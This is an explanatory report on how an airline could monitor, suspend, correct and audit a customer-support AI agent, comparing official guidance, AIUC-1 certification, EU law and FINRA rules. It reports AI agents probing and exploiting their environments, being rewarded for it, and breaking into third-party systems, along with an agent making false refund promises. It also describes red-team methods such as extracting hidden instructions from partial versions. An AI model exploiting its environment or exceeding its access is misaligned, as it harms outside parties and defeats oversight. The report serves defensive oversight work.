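The report lists complaints more reliably than it measures how common they are. The organisers took notes instead of recording the sessions, and the literature review stopped in June 2025, before most of the incidents that have put agents' behaviour in the news.

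### Why each alert needs a named owner

One workshop participant asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" OpenAI's experience shows what can happen when the answer is unclear. It had treated misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend, largely as a research question to discuss in publications. It therefore referred its agents' activity on the German wiki to research rather than security, SiliconANGLE reports. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes one training run in which agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their environment when their proper tools weren't working, and some were rewarded for it.

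An agent's owner may not act on complaints, as with the operator who left the matplotlib agent running after them. The owner of the airline's agent therefore needs a deadline and a deputy. A report of mild rudeness can wait until Monday, but for a possible privacy breach the airline might allow 15 minutes, during which the agent will send about 30 more emails. If neither person responds in that time, the mail server should stop the agent automatically.

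Covering all 168 hours of a week takes at least five full-time people, which is a lot for one agent. But airlines already staff an operations desk overnight, and someone there can read an alert and press a button without knowing anything about language models. An organisation with no night staff could let the agent send messages only during office hours and have it save overnight drafts for the morning.

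### Suspending the agent

Ana's email alone might justify no more than a note to the developers. But the duty owner asks for a search of the log, and it finds 37 other passengers who received similar promises over three weeks. None of those emails named a sum, so the overnight program missed them. The owner decides to suspend the agent, and the airline follows these steps:

1. **The duty owner gives the order.** The owner needs nobody's permission and faces no penalty for being wrong. A mistaken four-hour suspension delays about 480 emails, which is annoying but easy to put right. The airline can also list events that stop the agent without an order, such as an email to an address that never wrote in.
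2. **An engineer cuts off sending at the mail server.** The engineer cancels the agent's password for outgoing mail and its access to bookings, then confirms that a test email fails.
3. **The engineer freezes the queue.** Mail servers often retry messages that they couldn't deliver. If nobody holds the waiting emails, they may all go out as soon as someone restores the password. The airline should keep them as evidence and send none of them without a check.
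4. **The airline stops deleting logs.** Otherwise the routine clean-up may erase the earliest cases during the investigation.
5. **Waiting passengers get a fixed reply.** A person wrote it in advance. It gives a realistic time for an answer and a phone number for anyone travelling within 48 hours.

The backlog grows quickly because about 2,900 emails arrive each day, and answering them all at five minutes each would take about 30 full-time staff. The airline won't have 30 people free, so the staff it has should start with passengers who are about to fly. If the investigation shows that the fault affects only questions about money, the agent can keep drafting answers about baggage and seats for people to approve. At a minute each, six people could review a full day's drafts.

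The airline should rehearse these steps before it needs them. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) argues that companies must know how quickly they can stop an agent. In a rehearsal, the airline can measure the time from the alert to the last email sent. Rehearsals also often reveal problems, such as a password that only one engineer knows. Detection may take longer than the shutdown, as it did for AISI, which took three days to notice its agents' behaviour. The airline's agent would send about 8,600 emails in that time.

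### Correcting what people received

A person should write the corrections, not the suspended agent. In the same TechTarget article, the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata warns that an agent can make one wrong decision and then make things worse by acting on it. The message to Ana and the other 37 passengers should explain that the earlier promise was a mistake and say what the airline will do. If their fees average $110, paying everyone costs about $4,200, which is probably cheaper than arguing with them.

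A correction also has to reach someone who can use it. According to Reuters, OpenAI discovered in August that its agents had broken into an Australian government health portal in June. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, by email to a general inbox, and the prime minister called this unacceptable. The airline should send its corrections from an address that accepts replies, with a subject line that doesn't look like marketing. It should phone anyone flying within a day or two.

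If the agent has sent one passenger's itinerary to another, the airline should tell the passenger whose details leaked before it contacts the recipient, because only that passenger knows whether the recipient is a harmless stranger or a violent ex-partner. The airline should then ask the recipient to delete the email, although nobody can check for copies.

The airline can start notifying people before it finishes its investigation. According to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026), OpenAI has been notifying outside organisations as it verifies each case, starting with those whose security controls its models may have bypassed or whose services they may have impaired. A sensible order for the airline would be to notify people whose details were leaked, then people about to act on a wrong answer, then everyone else, though passengers who received only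 a rude sentence may prefer not to be reminded of it.

### Starting again

Anyone on duty can stop the agent, but only the reviewer who grants clearance should be able to restart it. Otherwise a manager with a backlog will be tempted to restart it too soon. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August of that year, OpenAI kept many research workloads paused until they could meet a tougher security standard. A restart condition like this is better than a fixed restart date, which could arrive before anyone has fixed the fault.

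The reviewer should ask what caused the false promises, whether the repaired agent has passed the retest required after any change, and whether the airline has written to all 38 passengers. The airline should also have added a check that would have caught the 37 emails, such as a search for promises of payment that name no amount. If nobody can find the cause, the agent could return, but every email that mentions money would go to staff without the agent reading it.

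For the repaired agent's first days back in service, people should approve its replies about money before they are sent. Before the repair, it made 38 false promises in about 3,000 emails about money, a rate of roughly 1.3%. If the repair did nothing, the chance of seeing about 235 drafts in a row without a false promise would be only 5%. That many emails about money arrive in less than two days, and one person can read the drafts in about four hours.

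## What official guidance, certification and law require

None of the outside rules and standards compared here would require the invented airline to red-team its support agent and then monitor it, and the binding rules mostly cover other subjects. Official advice comes closest. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom recommend both steps. Singapore's counterpart is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). *Statement 28* of the Australian government's AI standard covers testing. Companies can also seek a certificate, such as AIUC-1 or the one offered by HITRUST, a security certification body.

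| Text | Binding? | Whom it covers | Red-teaming | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners | No | Government, critical infrastructure and industry | Recommended, before and after release | Recommended, continuously |
| IMDA | No | Anyone deploying agents in Singapore | Suggested as a job for the security team | Recommended, continuously |
| *Statement 28* | Worded as duties | Australian government agencies | "Should" | Not covered |
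| AIUC-1 | Only for certificate holders | Mainly companies that sell agents | At least every three months | Partly required |
| HITRUST | Only for certificate holders | Organisations that run AI systems | At least once a year | Required |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Suppliers and users of AI in the EU | Only for makers of the most powerful general models | Mainly for high-risk systems |
| California privacy regulations | Yes | Larger businesses that automate important decisions | No | No |
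| FINRA Rule 2210 | Yes | US brokerage firms | No | Yes, as supervision of messages |

### Official guidance

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend that developers red-team an agent in a sealed environment before release, and that operators keep running exercises aimed at failures specific to agents. They also recommend that operators regularly test whether the agent can get past its safeguards, among which they count human reviewers. At the airline, a red team could therefore try to make the agent write a bad draft that a tired reviewer would approve.

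Besides reading what the agent sends, the agencies want operators to record tool calls and changes to memory and permissions, and to use several independent monitors that compare the agent's own reports with the system's logs. The airline's overnight check for matching staff requests does a small part of this. The agencies also want software to cut an agent's permissions automatically when the agent behaves unexpectedly. They admit that this monitoring produces enormous, repetitive logs in which useful signals are hard to find.

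The agencies are stricter about human approval than the airline is. They advise organisations to stop agents from producing high-impact outputs without a person's prior approval, and they rule out letting the agent decide when it needs approval. They also list network egress (data leaving the organisation's network) among the places for a human checkpoint. Every email to a passenger leaves the airline's network, so on a strict reading staff would have to approve all 20,000 a week. On a looser reading, they would approve only the emails that could do serious damage. The guidance gives some support to the looser reading, because it asks each organisation to classify its agents' actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility.

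The agencies also have doubts about the tests they recommend. Current methods for evaluating agents can give different results after a small change of wording, and they only partly reproduce real conditions. The agencies say these gaps can make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. Red-teaming is still worth doing because it can find faults, but these limits are a good reason to put more trust in a booking lookup that can't return a stranger's record than in 670 failed attempts to extract one.

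Singapore launched its framework for agentic AI in January 2026 and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

Before release, IMDA wants organisations to test whether the agent completes its tasks, follows its procedures, uses the right tools in the right order, and copes with errors and unusual cases. Most of this is functional testing. Red-teaming appears elsewhere, in a list of a cybersecurity team's possible responsibilities. An airline could follow the testing chapter quite closely without testing how its agent handles a dishonest passenger. MDDI announced in January that IMDA was writing separate guidelines for testing agents, which may give more detailed advice.

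One of IMDA's case studies describes such a test. City Developments, a property company, worried that its internal agent, which answers staff questions from company data, would reveal figures to people without access to them. Testers from the consultancy Knovel used seven accounts and covered four areas of the business. They logged in with restricted accounts and worked gradually towards questions about other areas, such as a hotel's quarterly revenue, then compared the answers with what an authorised user received. They also gave the agent partly correct versions of its own hidden instructions to see whether it would fill in the rest. The airline's testers could similarly offer the agent five of the six characters in a stranger's booking code.

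IMDA lists "sending communications" among the irreversible actions for which organisations should consider requiring human approval. It also acknowledges that continuous human oversight of every agent becomes impractical at scale, but doesn't explain how a company that sends 20,000 emails a week should reconcile human approval with that limit.

Stability Solutions, another company in the framework, has employees read what outsiders write before its agent Howard sees it. They can remove prompt attacks and questions meant to extract secrets. The company also runs 26 internal agents with wide access to company information, and these prepare a restricted set of data for Howard, its first agent that talks to outsiders. Screening messages protects Howard from hostile strangers, but it wouldn't have helped in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, where a customer asked an innocent question and got a wrong answer.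 Screening the airline's incoming messages would also take about as much time as approving the replies. Stability Solutions expects to drop the check as Howard improves.

The May revision added measurements for organisations that do rely on human approval. They track how often reviewers reject or change what an agent proposes and how quickly they respond. The rejection rate can't replace the airline's planted drafts, but a very short response time can show that a reviewer hasn't read the draft, as when someone approves a 200-word email in four seconds.

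IMDA also added advice that small edits to the instructions can go through a light review, while a new model may need a full one. The airline's short retest after a small edit is an example of a light review.

*Statement 28* has the clearest wording of the three. Agencies "must" do negative testing, which means deliberately giving a system incorrect or harmful inputs, and test how it handles faults. They "should" red-team it. For the airline's agent, a negative test might include an email with a corrupted attachment, an impossible travel date, or a booking lookup that stops responding halfway through.

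An agency could use a fixed list for its negative tests and meet every "must" in the statement without learning how its agent responds to someone who keeps trying after a refusal.

### AIUC-1 and its quarterly tests

AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents, published by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American startup. Unlike the official guidance, it sets a timetable for testing. At least every three months, certified companies must have outside testers check the agent for harmful answers, answers outside its job, invented facts, unauthorised use of tools, and any other serious risk the company has identified. The standard also calls for adversarial testing at least every three months, including prompt injection and simulated malicious tool use.

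A company first decides which agent to submit. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, companies with several agents usually start with the riskiest, and AIUC's staff then help the applicant find and close gaps. An accredited auditor examines the company's controls. Schellman was the first firm authorised to do this, and BSI also offers the audit. Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation, describes a review of production code, configuration and logs, followed by thousands of adversarial prompts. AIUC, not the auditor, runs the technical tests and then issues the certificate.

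*AIUC-1 Certification*, a page by Fin, which sells AI customer-service agents, estimates that the whole process takes roughly four to ten weeks. The certificate is valid for 12 months, provided the quarterly tests continue. HITRUST, best known for certifying the security of health-care companies, asks for security evaluations such as red-teaming before an AI system is deployed and at least once a year after that. Quarterly testing is better at catching new kinds of attack, but neither schedule helps much if a company changes its agent the week after a test.

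AIUC-1 separately requires companies to decide which changes need formal approval, such as a new model or a material edit to the instructions, and to name someone to approve each. Its controls give a 10% change in test performance as an example of a material change. That threshold would be too loose for the airline. If the agent's success rate fell from 98% to 90%, the drop would be under 10%, but badly handled emails would rise from 400 a week to 2,000.

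The standard covers refunds better. AIUC gives an example in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its July 2026 response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. In the example, an agent attempts an unauthorised refund. The auditor looks for transaction limits, records of every tool call, and settings that restrict which tools the agent can use. An outside tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority. The report records what the tester found, whether the repair worked and what risk remains, and the organisation using the agent decides whether to accept that risk. This process is very close to the airline's own.

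Monitoring is less certain to be covered. The standard requires companies to log what an agent does and to watch for hostile inputs and unauthorised actions. But in a list matching its controls to the Board's proposals, AIUC describes flagging high-risk outputs for human review and letting people intervene in real time as optional. Ongoing monitoring across all the identified risks also applies only "when selected". A buyer who wants the equivalent of the airline's policy should therefore ask whether the seller selected all three.

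#### What a certificate may leave out

Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the seller decides what counts as its agent and which tools, data and uses the audit covers. Suppose an airline buys a support agent whose certificate covers a version that can only look up bookings, then connects it to the refund tool. The certificate is still genuine and in date, but no one has tested whether a passenger can talk this agent into issuing an improper refund.

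Public records may not show exactly what was certified. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* (2025), for a company that sells AI coaching for sales staff, gives the company's name, the version of the standard and a date, 21 July 2025, but no model version or list of tools. A buyer would have to ask Alpharun for those. Zeltser advises buyers to request the latest quarterly results as well, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

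AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that a supplier's certificate can inform a buyer's checks but can't establish that a particular installation is properly configured and controlled. It also warned that relying on a few testing firms may give everyone the same false confidence.

The other criticism is that the seller chooses and pays its auditor, who may hope for repeat business. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, helps applicants prepare, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Zeltser compares this to the way companies paid the credit-rating agencies that rated them, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

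AIUC's founders answer that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, since they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. This argument is fair for the agents AIUC insures, but weaker when a company gets the certificate without buying the insurance, because a lenient test would then put only AIUC's reputation at risk. AIUC discloses its commercial interest in outside assurance and says buyers should be free to use equivalent methods. The certificate still seems worth having as evidence that someone recently tested the agent by attacking it, since most sellers can't offer that much.

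### The law

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies that supply AI systems designed to deal directly with people to build them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. If the airline built its own support agent, the airline would probably count as the supplier, and the simplest way to comply would be a sentence at the top of each email saying that it comes from an AI.

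The Act requires adversarial testing from the makers of general-purpose models powerful enough to pose what it calls systemic risk. The company that supplies the airline's model may therefore have a legal duty to red-team it, but the airline has no such duty for its agent. The Act's monitoring duties for high-risk systems cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring, but not answering passengers' emails. An untested agent that tells everyone it is an AI could satisfy the Act's rule for chatbots and still give a thousand passengers the wrong refund deadline. The airline would then have to worry about consumer law, as the company in the Hamm case did.

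From 1 January 2027, California's privacy regulations will generally require a business that uses automated technology in place of human judgment for significant decisions to let people opt out or appeal to a person with the authority to change the decision. Significant decisions are those about finance or lending, housing, education, employment and health care. A loan decision by a bank's agent would be covered, though an ordinary airline refund probably wouldn't. A person who can only repeat the agent's answer doesn't meet the appeal requirement. The same standard would be sensible for an airline's complaints desk.

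#### Brokers' letters and FINRA Rule 2210

The closest legal precedent for the airline's policy is Rule 2210 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates brokerage firms in the United States. The rule was written for human beings, and it sorts written messages to retail investors by how many people receive them. A message that goes to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days is a retail communication, and a qualified supervisor generally has to approve it before use. A message to 25 or fewer is correspondence, which the firm can supervise in other ways.

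Under FINRA's supervision rule, a firm that doesn't review all correspondence before it goes out must train its staff in its procedures, document the training, and check that the procedures are followed. A broker can then write to a client without asking permission each time. Red-team clearance and monitoring do much the same for an agent, but clearance also includes a week of people trying to trick the agent, which broker training usually doesn't.

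FINRA applies the same rules to messages written by chatbots as to those written by people, and the firm is responsible for both. A chatbot's message may be correspondence, a retail communication or a message to institutional investors, depending on its content, who receives it and how many people receive it.

The 25-recipient threshold works less well for agents than for people, because an agent may send the same wrong answer in slightly different words to everyone who asks. If the airline were a brokerage and its 40 weekly answers about bereavement fares counted as a single communication, it would pass 25 recipients in the first week and need approval in advance. If each answer counted separately, the firm could rely on checks after sending. A cautious firm could have a supervisor approve standard answers to common questions and let the agent choose among them.

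FINRA Rule 2210 doesn't require red-teaming. A brokerage could meet FINRA's standards for supervising its chatbot and still not learn about a new way to trick the chatbot until a customer uses it.

### What sellers disclose

An airline that buys its agent has to rely partly on what the seller reveals, and most sellers reveal little. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, compiled by researchers at several universities, examined 30 prominent agents using public information and correspondence with their developers. It found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23.

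These figures measure disclosure, and some of the 25 developers had probably run tests they kept private. It would also be a mistake to publish a working attack before fixing the fault. But the airline can't tell a seller with private results from one with no results unless it asks. The best time to ask is before it signs the contract, when it can insist on seeing the latest tests, notice before the model changes, and the right to run its own attacks.

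### What an auditor could ask for

An auditor needs to know whether the airline's controls exist and whether they work. A written procedure is evidence that a control exists. As evidence that it works, AIUC suggests configurations, activity logs, demonstrations and test results. The auditor might pick ten sent emails at random and ask staff to reconstruct how each was produced, including which version of the agent wrote it, which records the agent looked up and every check the email passed.

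Guidance differs on whether an agent's written reasoning belongs in that file. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners want operators to monitor internal reasoning as well as actions. AIUC objects that the reasoning a model displays may not match the steps it took, and that storing it can expose private information. IMDA gives a similar warning about using it as an explanation. The airline can reconcile the two positions by using displayed reasoning as a hint about where to look. If the agent writes that it checked the fare rules, the auditor should check the log for that lookup.

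Much of the evidence will already be in the clearance record. The last column lists findings an auditor should investigate further, although some will have innocent explanations.

| Question | Evidence to request | Reason to look harder |
|---|---|---|
| Does the airline know about all its agents? | The inventory, compared with the accounts that send mail | An account that sends automated mail and isn't listed |
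| Is the agent in use the one the reviewer cleared? | The clearance record beside the live model version, instructions, tools and permissions | An edit made after the signature |
| Who attacked it, and how? | Test plan, dates, testers' names and employers, kinds of attack, saved conversations | One overall success rate with no conversations behind it |
| Did it meet standards set beforehand? | Dated pass marks and results for each rule, including failed runs | Pass marks written after the results |
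| Did the repairs work? | Each finding, its repair, and retests with both attacks and honest requests | A finding closed without a retest |
| Who accepted the remaining risk? | Signed decision with reasons, and any exceptions with their end dates | The launch manager's signature |
| Do the limits hold? | A demonstration in which someone tries to make the agent email a stranger or pay a refund | A limit that exists only in the agent's instructions |
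| Does anyone act on alerts? | Alerts with response times and outcomes, and results from planted drafts | Hundreds of alerts closed within seconds |
| Can the airline stop the agent? | The last rehearsal, with the time from the order to the final email | A password that only one engineer knows |
| What has gone wrong so far? | Incidents and near misses, causes, corrections sent to passengers, and new checks | A year of service without a single near miss |
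| What does the supplier promise? | Contract terms on model changes and audit rights, certificate scope, latest quarterly results | A certificate that doesn't name the tools the airline uses |
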